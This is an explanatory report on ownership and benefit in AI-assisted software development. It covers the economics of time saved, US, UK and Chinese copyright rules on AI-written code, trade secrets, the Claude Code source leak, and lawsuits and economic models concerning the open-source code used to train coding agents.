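# Who Owns and Who Benefits from Work Done with AI: The Case of Software Development

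## What it means to own and to benefit from software work

Software development is the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. For most of its history, people typed the code by hand. Since 2022, AI tools have written a growing share of it. These tools run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and code to produce more of the same. The newest tools, called coding agents, plan, write, run and revise code over many steps, either beside a developer or on their own. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the new code at some of the largest technology companies. Economists, lawyers and programmers disagree about who gains from this and what, if anything, programmers have lost.

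A salaried developer at a company that sells invoicing software needs to build a feature that lets customers export their invoices to a spreadsheet. A few years ago, this would have taken a week. Now the developer describes the feature to a coding agent, corrects it twice and has working code by the end of the afternoon. Who owns the export feature? Who benefits from the time saved? Has the developer gained four free days, or lost the part of the job that was worth doing?

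Suppose the feature is worth $5,000 to the company's customers and the developer costs $60 an hour. Writing the code by hand takes 40 hours and costs $2,400. With the agent, it takes four hours and costs $290, including $50 in agent fees. The surplus, or the value of the work minus its cost, rises from $2,600 to $4,710, and the argument over who benefits is about who gets the extra $2,110.

A salary makes it harder to tell who gains, because the company pays for the other 36 hours whether or not anything useful happens in them. The company gets the saving only if it fills those hours with other work or eventually employs fewer people. If the developer finishes the feature and takes the remaining hours off, the developer gets the benefit instead.

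### Three senses of ownership

A programmer who says "my code" might mean any of three things. One is legal title, the right to decide who may copy, change or sell the code. Another is a claim on the money, which is a right to share in what the code earns, or at least a realistic expectation of doing so. The third is psychological ownership, the feeling that the code is "mine", whatever the law says.

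Most employed programmers never had legal title to the code they write. In the United States, the rule of work made for hire makes the employer the legal author of what employees create within their jobs. The rule predates coding agents, so a developer who wrote an export feature by hand in 2019 didn't own it either. When employed programmers complain that AI has taken something from them, they have rarely lost title. They may have lost some of their claim on the money, which for an employee mostly means wages and the bargaining power behind them, or they may have lost the feeling that the work is theirs.

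The feeling of ownership is harder to dismiss when programmers describe its absence. In *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, an essay on software engineers' working conditions, Srinivasa Desikan (2026) quotes a junior engineer at a large San Francisco company who had become "basically a proxy to Claude Code", the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The engineer passed a manager's instructions on to the agent, and mostly felt grief that a skill that had taken years to build was now available to anyone.

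Developers can also lose their understanding of the software they build. The same essay describes a team of students who got stuck in the seventh or eighth week of a project. Even small changes broke the program, and the students couldn't explain why they had designed it the way they did. Their teacher, the software engineering researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, uses the term "cognitive debt" for the gap between a system and its makers' understanding of it. It is hard to feel that a program is yours if you can't explain how it works. One engineer and one student team can't show how common these losses are, but they do show that someone can experience them without any change in title or pay.

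The three senses diverge in a different way for people who work on other terms. A freelance contractor in the United States generally starts out holding the copyright and then signs it over, because clients usually require that in the contract. How the contractor charges matters more to them than who holds the copyright. A contractor who charges $60 an hour used to earn $2,400 for the export feature and now earns $240 using the agent. One who quoted a fixed $2,400 and pays the agent's fees keeps $2,350 for an afternoon's work, almost ten times as much per hour as before, at least until clients find out how long the job takes.

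Founders, too, usually assign their code to the company, so they own shares rather than the code itself. If the company can build its product with fewer engineers and its competitors don't catch up, those shares are worth more, and the founder benefits even without writing any code.

Open-source volunteers are in nearly the opposite position to employees. They often keep the copyright in the code they contribute, but they publish it under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. They have no automatic claim on the money it generates, even when large companies build products on it. Much of their reward is reputation and the feeling of having made something, so a tool that weakens that feeling takes away a larger share of a volunteer's reward than of an employee's.

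Developers who work independently can keep the time AI saves them and still find the work exhausting. Simon Willison, who co-created Django, a widely used framework for building websites, chooses his own hours and projects, so any time the agents save him is his. He can run four agents at once on four different problems, but by Srinivasa Desikan's account he is worn out by around eleven in the morning.

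### From an idea to a program that people use

Writing code is one of several steps in software development, and most disputes about AI and productivity are about the other steps. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sets out the usual sequence, which the export feature can illustrate.

Someone opens an issue, an entry in the project's task list that describes what should change. Developers discuss it until they agree on what to build, and one of them takes it on. That developer writes the code on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version unchanged. From time to time, the developer groups related changes into a commit, which has a short description and which the team can later reverse. When the feature looks finished, the developer submits a pull request, asking the team to merge the branch into the main version. Colleagues review the code,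 request changes and eventually merge it. The team then packages the project into a release, with a version number and a list of what is new. Customers still have to find the feature and want to use it.

A company that sells software earns its money at the end of this chain, so it earns nothing from a commit or from a pull request still waiting for review. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied some 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from the records of 718 firms. They found that after firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. The extra time colleagues spend on review offsets some of the time the developer saves.

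### Three generations of tools

Demirer and colleagues sort AI coding tools by how much of this sequence the tools cover.

AI coding tools began as autocomplete. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many developers store and share code, launched its Copilot tool in June 2022, some months before ChatGPT. As the developer types, Copilot suggests the next few lines, which the developer accepts or ignores. The developer still writes the program, only faster, and the steps after writing it stay the same.

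Agents that work beside the developer, such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor, began to spread in early 2025. The developer describes a task in ordinary language. The agent then navigates the existing code, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. The developer watches, approves or rejects the changes, and remains responsible for fitting them into the rest of the program. The afternoon spent on the export feature is an example of this way of working.

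Some coding agents can work without a developer present. On May 19, 2025, GitHub introduced one that developers can assign issues to, as they would to a colleague. The agent runs on a rented machine in a data centre, where it finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and prepares a draft pull request. GitHub then notifies the developer, who can ask for revisions or merge the result. The developer may not see the code until it is ready for review.

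Demirer and colleagues point out that the boundary between the two sorts of agent is blurry, since Codex and Claude Code can work in either way. A developer might go back and forth with an agent over one small function, then leave the same agent to do a larger job alone. How closely the developer was involved matters for all three senses of ownership. It affects whether the code feels like the developer's own and how easily the employer could give the job to someone else. It also bears on title, because US copyright protects only expression that a human created.

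### How much code AI writes in late 2026

The highest figures come from the companies that build the tools. Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to a Chinese financial news item, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In June, a company essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark put the share at more than 80% of merged code (Fortune, 2026). Agents do some of this work with little supervision. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

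The share of Google's new code generated by AI also rose, from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai put the share at 75% on April 22, 2026, subject to engineers' approval of the code.

Other estimates are lower and less certain. Nine in ten developers who answered a 2026 survey by JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, used coding agents at least once a week. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) takes its 47% figure from the same survey. Sonar, which sells software for checking code, asked 1,149 technology professionals about 2025, and on average they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed. EconoTimes notes that nobody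 has measured the share for the whole industry.

These percentages measure different things. Google's covers new code, Anthropic's covers contributions, and Sonar's is based on respondents' guesses. AI-assisted code is also not the same as AI-generated code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a sceptical look at an earlier claim of the same size, relies on precise statements of what a company measured and questions its chief executive's predictions. By that standard, a securities filing is better evidence than a remark in an interview, because it carries legal liability for false statements. The filing would be stronger evidence if it fully defined "contribution".

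Even a perfect measure of the share of code written by AI would be a poor guide to how much faster the work goes. Suppose a developer used to write 100 lines a day, still writes 100, and now has an agent that adds 900 more. AI writes 90% of the code but has replaced none of the developer's typing. Whether the developer is ten times as productive depends on what the 900 lines are for. In an earlier survey of its own engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that they used Claude in 60% of their work and reported a productivity gain of 50%. If those self-reports are accurate, the gain is large but far less than tenfold.

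### Who might keep the gain

Suppose, then, that the invoicing company really does save its $2,110. There are several rival accounts of where the money ends up.

The employer may keep the hours that AI saves. The company owns the feature and sets the developer's salary, and it isn't obliged to raise that salary because the developer finished in an afternoon. It can assign another feature the next morning. The programmer Steve Yegge calls the resulting problem of who keeps the saved hours the "AI vampire".

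Skilled workers might do better. If anyone can produce code, people who can tell whether it is any good become the scarce ones, and companies may have to pay more to keep them. Srinivasa Desikan finds that the engineers who benefit tend to be senior and to work in richer countries, so this would be a gain for part of the profession and possibly a loss for the rest.

Both of them could lose the money to competition. Other invoicing companies can buy the same agents. If they all add export features at a fraction of the old cost, none can charge much for the feature, and customers get the $2,110 through lower prices or better software.

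The companies that sell the agents could raise the $50 fee in the example to almost $2,160 before the invoicing company would do better to go back to writing code by hand. Only competition among AI vendors keeps the fee well below that. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Payments to its suppliers of computing power, together with its other costs, therefore exceeded what its customers paid that quarter.

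It may also be that little has changed, and that there is less to divide than the example suggests. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) compare software work to a sandwich, with execution as the middle layer between deciding what to build and delivering it. They argue that AI compresses the middle, but that the outer layers resist automation in ways that more capable models alone won't overcome. The evidence on output fits at least part of this argument. Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers who adopt all three generations of tools make 180% more commits but only 30% more releases.

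If deciding on the export feature, reviewing it and getting it to customers takes three weeks, cutting the coding from a week to an afternoon shortens the whole job from four weeks to a little over three. If two colleagues each need five extra hours to check code that nobody on the team wrote, their time uses up $600 of the $2,110.

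## Who holds legal title to code written with AI

Legal ownership of the export feature depends partly on how the developer and the agent divided the work, which the company may never have recorded. Copyright in the United States requires a human author, so a lawyer would first look for the parts of the code that a person created. If there are any, the lawyer would then determine who counts as their author, which may be the employer, and whether a contract has since transferred the rights. If there are none, nobody holds a copyright, and the company has to control the code by other means. Ownership of the older code used to train AI models is a separate dispute.

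### The human authorship requirement

Copyright gives its holder the exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt a work. It arises automatically when someone writes the work down, and the bar for creativity is very low. But it covers only the way a person expresses an idea. Nobody can hold a copyright in exporting invoices to a spreadsheet, only in a particular piece of code that does it. US law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and this matters a great deal for software, where much of the code takes the form it does because it has to work. Jahner (2026), in *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software’s Thin Copyright Shield*, describes software's protection as already flimsy before AI-written code threatened it further. (Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and leaving AI to write it.)

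The leading case on AI authorship, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), is about a picture. Stephen Thaler, who develops AI systems, applied to the U.S. Copyright Office to register an image that he described as "autonomously created" by a computer algorithm. The office refused, and a district court upheld the refusal in 2023. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. agreed in 2025, holding that a human must be the author of a work "in the first instance". The Supreme Court declined to review the case on March 2, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*), which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

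Thaler had said that he played no part in making the image, so the courts never had to decide how much human involvement would have been enough for copyright. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* describes this as the gap in the ruling. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether a developer who spends an afternoon instructing and correcting an agent has been involved enough.

### Prompts, edits and arrangement

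The fullest official guidance on that gap is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025). The Office concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone don't make someone the author of what an AI system produces, because a prompt conveys ideas and the system determines how they are expressed. As an example, staff asked a chatbot for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The system filled in details the prompt had left out, such as the cat's breed and pose, and gave the cat a human hand to hold the paper. The same prompt produced a very different picture the second time. The Office also concluded that repeatedly revising a prompt doesn't help, because each result is still left to chance and copyright depends on originality rather than effort.

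The Office drew on older cases about people who commission work from others. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a company claimed to be the author of a program it had commissioned. The court said that supplying the idea for a program no more makes someone its author than supplying the disk it is stored on. But in *Andrien* (1991), a man who told a printer in detail how to rescale and reletter his maps remained their author, because the printer had only carried out his design.

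A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. Like the printer, it adds no creative choices, so the programmer is also the author of the translated version. A coding agent that builds an export feature from a short description, by contrast, has to choose names, divide the work among functions and decide what happens when an invoice has no date. Choices like these can count as authorship when a person makes them.

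Some legal scholars think the Copyright Office is too strict. Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told it that someone who instructs an AI system in enough detail should count as the result's author. Their argument is more plausible for software than for pictures, because a software specification can run to many pages and describe every function.

The dice comparison also fits coding agents poorly, because an agent usually keeps the existing code and changes the part the developer complained about, rather than making something wholly new each time. The U.S. Copyright Office is more generous towards tools that work like this, accepting that a user who selects and regenerates only one region of an image may control enough of the result to be an author, depending on the case. A footnote in its report lists a ChatGPT feature for revising documents and code as a similar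 tool. But the report appeared just as coding agents were beginning to spread, and it doesn't discuss a developer who spends hours steering one.

A developer has a stronger claim to copyright when some of their own code remains in the result. The Office registered an image that an AI system had made from an artist's drawing, but the registration covered only the parts of the drawing still visible in the image. Someone who pastes in a rough function and asks an agent to fix the bugs is in a similar position. FSFE's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), a legal guide from the Free Software Foundation Europe, notes that such fixes can be made in only a limited number of ways, so the human's version tends to remain recognisable.

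People can also hold copyright in their edits to AI output and in a creative arrangement of it. For *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated images, the Copyright Office protected the text and the author's arrangement of text and images, but not the individual images. FSFE compares this to a program assembled from generated modules, in which the developer could own the program as a whole without owning each module. The comparison is sensible but may overstate the developer's rights, because copyright doesn't cover choices that function dictates, and programmers often arrange modules in the only way that works well, while comic artists arrange panels for effect.

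### The case that could settle the status of prompts

Jason Allen is challenging the Office's position in federal court in Colorado. He used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place in a digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he refined it through more than 600 prompts and argues that using AI is no different from using a camera. The Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a photographer can be an author, because the photographer poses the subject, chooses the costume and arranges the scene.

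In *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office argues that Allen supplied ideas and then picked his favourite result. The Office was willing to protect the changes he made afterwards in Photoshop, but it refused registration because he wouldn't disclaim the part Midjourney had generated. It says it has granted thousands of registrations for works made with AI, up from the hundreds it reported a year earlier, so using AI doesn't in itself rule out protection.

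*Allen v. Perlmutter* was still pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). The judge could decide it on the missing disclaimer and say little about prompts. Even a broad ruling would not give salaried developers ownership of code they generate by prompting at work. Their employers would own that code if prompting can make someone an author, and otherwise nobody would own it.

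No court appears to have ruled yet on whether AI-generated code has copyright. The best-known cases are from the United States and concern pictures, and *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) argues that they are weak support for the popular belief that AI works are never protected. Guadamuz, a legal scholar, points out that if the belief were right, one of the world's most profitable industries would be moving into the public domain, which would remove the basis for software licences, company valuations and mergers. He suggests that existing law may already offer ways to avoid this. Judges or legislators might well act to prevent such consequences, but that possibility doesn't settle what a company owns today.

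### Employers, contractors and AI vendors

Companies own most commercial code because of the rule on work made for hire. Under that rule, the employer is the author from the start, so the employee never has a copyright to sell or withhold.

A freelance programmer, unlike an employee, is an author of the code they write for a client. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a nonprofit commissioned a sculpture, gave the sculptor detailed directions and then claimed authorship. The Supreme Court found that the sculptor was an independent contractor and an author of the work. A written agreement can make a commissioned work "made for hire" only if the work falls into a category listed in the statute, and ordinary software doesn't. Clients therefore need a written assignment of the copyright, which contractors usually sign.

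An employer owns by default only what its employee contributed to AI output, although people often say it owns all of it. The rest has no human author, and the rule on work made for hire only determines who counts as the author of a human work. The U.S. Copyright Office also rules out treating an AI agent as the company's employee, on the grounds that AI systems aren't authors and can't enter into binding contracts.

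In *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote*, Evren warns developers that agent-written code may be "uncopyrightable" or "owned by your employer". An employer can't own the copyright in uncopyrightable lines, but one program can easily contain both kinds of code.

Assignment clauses have the same limit. A contractor who signs over all rights in unedited agent output transfers no copyright, because none exists. The contractor may be in breach if the contract also promised the client full copyright in everything delivered.

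Companies that sell coding agents commonly state in their terms that the customer owns the output, or that the vendor assigns the customer any rights it has. This stops the vendor from claiming the customer's code later. But the vendor didn't write the code either, so it has no copyright to pass on. And a contract between an AI vendor and the invoicing company doesn't bind a rival that never signed it.

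### Two ways to build the export feature

Suppose the developer types "add a button that exports invoices to a spreadsheet", runs the result once and accepts it unchanged. The developer contributed only an idea. The agent wrote every line of the code, and another run would probably have produced different lines. In the Copyright Office's view, copyright does not protect the feature. The developer's employment contract does not change this, and neither would an assignment clause if a contractor had typed the same sentence. The older, human-written parts of the invoicing program keep their protection, but a rival that lawfully obtained the code could copy the export feature. Bloomberg Law's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* (2026) describes companies as sacrificing copyright, "knowingly or not", for speed.

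Now suppose the developer first plans the feature in three parts, which will select the invoices, convert dates and currencies, and write the file. The developer writes 200 lines that define these parts and how they exchange data, the agent adds another 800, and the developer then rewrites 300 of the agent's lines. There is now a good case for copyright in the 200 original lines and the 300 rewritten ones, except where the code's function dictated how they were written, and a weaker case for copyright in the arrangement of the whole. Anyone may still copy the 500 lines the developer left unchanged. If the developer is an employee, the company is the legal author of the protected parts. A contractor owns them until the assignment takes effect.

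The original afternoon's work, with its two corrections, is closer to the one-line prompt. If those corrections were instructions rather than manual edits, the Office would probably say they conveyed additional ideas.

It can be difficult to prove who wrote what. A project's history usually records which developer submitted a change, but it doesn't necessarily distinguish the developer's lines from the agent's. That matters if the company wants to sue, because it generally has to register a US work first, and the Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material unless the amount is trivial. Some companies are preparing by documenting what their engineers contribute and keeping people involved in the most valuable projects, according to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*.

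### The same code in Britain and China

Code from the one-line prompt might have a better chance of copyright protection in the United Kingdom. A 1988 statute gives fifty years of protection to works that a computer generates without a human author, and it names as author the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". For the export feature, that person could be the developer who typed the prompt, the company that paid for the agent or perhaps the vendor that built it. FSFE notes that no court has yet tested the provision on the output of a language model. An employer in Britain therefore has a plausible claim to unedited output that it would lack in the United States, but relying on that claim would be risky.

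Chinese law, like US law, requires human authorship, but one Chinese court has found it much more readily. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that a man was the author of an image he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. He had chosen more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result, and the court found that the image reflected his own intellectual achievement. The U.S. Copyright Office points out that the ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts. Still, the ruling is hard to reconcile with the Office's refusal to treat Allen's 600 prompts as authorship. German courts may take a position between the two. A Munich court recently denied protection to three AI-generated logos but, by FSFE's account, accepted that successive rounds of prompting could lead to output that reflects the user's personality.

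Copyright is national, so a company that sells the same program in all these countries could own the export feature in one and not in another.

### Control without copyright

A company can still use trade-secret law to protect code that has no copyright. The law covers information that is valuable because others don't know it, whether or not a human wrote it, as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The invoicing company can store its code in a private repository, require employees and contractors to keep it confidential, and run the software on its own servers, so that customers can use the export button without seeing the code behind it.

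These protections are narrower than copyright. Tsang, Patel and Hayes, in *When Code Writes Itself*, note that trade secrets don't prevent a competitor from developing the same thing independently or taking a product apart to learn how it works. Confidentiality clauses bind only the people who agree to them. Once the code is public, people who had no part in the leak can generally use it, whereas copyright would have allowed the company to pursue them too. Tsang, Patel and Hayes also expect patents to become more important, because a patent can cover a method whatever code carries it out. But a patent takes time and money to obtain, and it needs a human inventor.

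Losing copyright protection for a small feature may not matter much. A rival that has seen the export button can have its own agent build one for about $290, so copying the code would save it $290 at most. Copyright never prevented rivals from offering the same feature. It only forced them to write their own version, which used to cost $2,400. The loss is bigger for large programs whose many parts took years to get right, because copying one would still save a competitor a great deal.

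If the employer has no copyright in AI-written code, the employee doesn't gain ownership of it. A developer who leaves for a competitor can't take the code because the duty of confidentiality and trade-secret law still apply. If the code becomes public, the developer may use it on the same terms as everyone else. The developer can't license it, sell it or demand a share of what it earns.

Open-source volunteers may be worse off than before. They rely on copyright to enforce licence conditions, such as a requirement that anyone who distributes a modified version share it under the same terms. As FSFE explains, nobody can attach such conditions to code in the public domain. A volunteer who publishes unedited agent output under such a licence cannot stop a company from ignoring the licence.

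### The Claude Code leak

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, one of its main products. A public release included a source map, a debugging file that connects the compact code a company ships to the readable code its programmers work on. Thomsons' *Beyond Copyright* (2026) traces the mistake to one missing line in a configuration file. After someone posted the discovery on social media, copies of the code spread across GitHub within hours, according to Mondaq's *AI Code Leak Exposes the Fault Lines of Copyright*. Anthropic sent takedown notices that removed roughly 8,100 GitHub repositories overnight, but the code remained widely available.

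Those notices relied on copyright. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website that promptly removes material after a valid notice avoids liability for hosting it, so websites usually comply without investigating who owns the material. The 8,100 removals are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic owned the code. If a user had formally disputed a notice, Anthropic would have had to sue to keep the copy offline, and its claim to authorship would have come under scrutiny.

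Anthropic's publicity could have made that lawsuit awkward. wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a post on a programmer's blog, collects public statements that Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code, along with one engineer's claim that he submitted 49 pull requests in two days without writing any of the code himself. The post argues that such statements undermine any claim to human authorship. It also rejects the reply that people designed the system and the AI only implemented it, because copyright doesn't cover ideas.

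The blog is right that a general plan for a program is an idea, but it goes too far if it means that Anthropic owns nothing. Copyright could still cover the remaining tenth of the code, human edits to the AI's lines, and any creative arrangement of the parts. Someone who copied the entire program would probably have copied some of that material, but someone who took only selected functions might have copied nothing that Anthropic owned. Anthropic would have needed good records to show otherwise.

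Even full copyright wouldn't have stopped competitors from reading the leaked code and learning how the product works. But the leak exposed the tool's code, not the Claude models it depends on. Those models run on servers that Anthropic controls, so Anthropic could still require an account from anyone who wanted to use a copy of the tool with Claude.

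## Programmers' past work as an input: training data, licences and machine rewrites

The Claude models, like the models behind every other coding agent, learned to program from code that other people wrote. Volunteers published much of that code for free. When an agent builds the export feature, it relies on patterns from thousands of earlier programs that read dates, convert currencies and write spreadsheets. The invoicing company pays the AI vendor $50. The people who wrote those earlier programs get nothing, and nobody involved could readily name them.

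### How published code becomes a paid product

Programmers who publish code usually keep some rights in it. Much of the public code on GitHub comes with an open-source licence, and these licences commonly require attribution, which means that anyone who copies the code or builds on it must include the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice.

AI companies start by collecting this code in bulk. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) recounts one lawsuit's description of Copilot's training data as including "all available public GitHub repositories". During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of code, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers whenever the prediction is off. The finished model consists of those numbers, which capture patterns in the code but don't include a list of who contributed what.

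A developer then types a prompt, and the model generates a likely continuation. The result is usually new code that resembles many older programs, but occasionally it is a near-copy of one of them. Either way, the author's name and the licence terms generally don't come with it, so even a willing developer wouldn't know there was an author to credit or a licence to follow. Volunteers are rewarded mostly with reputation, so losing the name can mean losing most of their reward.

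### Where *Doe v. GitHub* stands

A group of anonymous programmers who had published code on GitHub brought the lawsuit against GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. Their complaint gives examples of Copilot reproducing their code "essentially verbatim". By 2026, two rounds of dismissals and amendments had reduced the case to three claims, none of them for ordinary copyright infringement. Two allege breach of contract. The third relies on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name or licence terms.

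On September 16, 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states rejected the third claim. It accepted that the programmers faced a real risk of harm and could sue, but held that Copilot makes a new work that never had the name on it, rather than removing the name from an existing copy. The court declined to consider the programmers' second argument, which was about the training data rather than the output, because they had forfeited it. Other programmers could still raise it. The two contract claims weren't part of the appeal and can go ahead in the lower court.

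CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that had filed a brief for the defendants, overstates the ruling by crediting it with saving AI training. The association had argued that training is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission, but the court decided a narrower question about missing names. CCIA concedes that AI-generated code can still lead to liability, and that close similarity between two programs can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the author's details. The ruling also had support outside industry. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed it on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, as a win for programmers too.

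### Learning from public code, or taking it

Programmers have always learned by reading each other's code, without owing anyone for it. Defenders of AI training argue that a model does much the same thing, extracting general patterns, which copyright doesn't protect, and mostly producing new programs. They also point out that open-source authors chose to make their work available to everyone, including large companies.

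The opposing argument is that AI companies use code on a scale that no person could. Someone who studies a date-handling library can't then write code for millions of paying customers at once. An AI company copies the whole library, along with millions of others, and sells a product that does part of the work of the programmers who wrote them. Those programmers gave permission, but only on conditions that the company may not be meeting.

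The largest settlement so far, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, gives little support to either side in the dispute over code. A group of authors sued over the use of their books, and in June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The settlement covered books, not code, and the legal pressure behind it came from piracy, which programmers would struggle to allege about code they had put on a public website themselves.

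Rights holders have done better in a case about legal research. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters won again, on appeal, against its former rival Ross Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Ross had trained its system on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database, and the judges found that this wasn't fair use. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross has asked the full court to reconsider. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the panel said this was not a generative AI case.

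Fair use may depend largely on whether the new product competes with the original. Ross used Westlaw's material to build a substitute for Westlaw, and harm to the market for the original counts against fair use. A free library has no sales to lose, so its developers may have difficulty showing such harm, even if they lose consulting work or recognition because of a coding agent.

Based on the rulings so far, AI vendors seem to have the stronger legal case on public code, so they may not need permission to use it. That wouldn't resolve the complaint that the people who supplied the code have no share in the proceeds, though a share might be small. If AI companies paid another $1.5 billion and divided it equally among the 6.15 million GitHub contributors in a 2026 study of open-source careers, each would get about $244.

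### What happens when users stop visiting the project

Volunteers might lose more from what AI does to their projects now than from the use of their old code. Developers who choose a library themselves read its documentation, report bugs and may notice that the maintainer sells a paid version or takes consulting work. If an agent chooses the library, they may never learn its name. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of the consequences.

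In the model, a developer invests in building a project before knowing how good it will be. They publish it only if the expected reward justifies the work of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. The reward grows with the number of users, who pick a package and decide whether to use it directly or through AI. The crucial assumption is that people who use it through AI bring the maintainer no reward. If *v* is the share of use that goes through AI, the reward per user falls to (1 − *v*) times its old level.

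AI also makes software cheaper to build, which has the opposite effect. If only developers use AI and the users of their projects keep visiting as before, the model predicts more and better projects. Problems arise when users also turn to AI instead of visiting the projects.

If 70% of use goes through AI, then under the paper's preferred assumptions development costs fall by about 12%, but the reward per user falls by 70%. The reward could fall by only 11% without reducing the number of developers who start projects. The number of published packages drops by 70%, while their average quality falls by only about 5% because the weakest projects are the first to stay unpublished. The benefit to users, counting the convenience of AI, changes in proportion to (1 − *v*)^0.375, where *v* is the share of use that goes through AI, so it is about 36% lower. Part of the loss comes from a feedback loop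 in which developers build new software out of existing packages, so a poorer supply of packages makes the next ones more expensive to develop.

These percentages deserve little weight. Koren and colleagues had no direct estimate of how readily users swap one open-source package for another, so they used a figure from a study of video games sold between 1994 and 2002. The direction of the result is more robust, but it also depends on assumptions that could be wrong.

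One assumption is that users find it easier to switch between direct and AI-assisted use of a package than between different packages. If the opposite were true, the gains from cheaper development would outweigh the losses to users. Maintainers might also get money from other sources. Companies and foundations already pay for some open-source work, and AI vendors could share subscription revenue with the maintainers of packages their agents use, as music streaming services do with musicians. But this money would have to replace nearly all the lost income. At 70% AI use, people who use packages through AI would have to bring in at least 84% as much as direct users do. If they brought in nothing, at least 84% of maintainers' income would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software.

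The model also assumes that the cost of publishing and maintaining a package is fixed, which may be its weakest point. The number of published packages is proportional to the reward divided by this cost. If agents also cut this cost by 70%, the number wouldn't fall, though the average package would be worse. So far, however, AI has sometimes added to maintainers' work. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said 20% of the security reports he received in 2025 were AI-generated junk, which volunteers had to spend hours checking.

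The clearest real example of the mechanism is Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling websites. Its downloads have kept rising, but its creator reported in early 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue was down close to 80%. This is what the model predicts, but Tailwind is a single project, and its revenue may have fallen for other reasons.

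### Fewer questions, and careers that look much the same

Programmers also used to publish answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where they explained bugs to strangers and earned public reputation points. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) counted 207,000 new questions in March 2014, the site's busiest month, and 986 in September 2026.

The decline began years before ChatGPT, so AI does not explain all of it. The September figure is 99.1% below the 2022 level, which implies that the site had already lost almost half of its monthly questions by 2022. ChatGPT seems to have made the decline worse. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that it reduced activity by about 25% within six months, compared with similar sites whose users had limited access to it.

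Former contributors lose an audience and perhaps a way to show employers what they know. They don't necessarily share in the money their answers still earn. Contributors were not party to the May 2024 deal under which Stack Overflow, the company hosting their answers, agreed to supply its content to OpenAI.

There is less evidence that who succeeds in open source has changed. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) reconstructs the public work of those 6.15 million GitHub contributors. For the 908,000 whose projects publish packages, it measures success by how many other packages came to rely on each project. It then separates a contributor's lasting advantage, which could reflect skill, visibility or position, from luck and temporary momentum.

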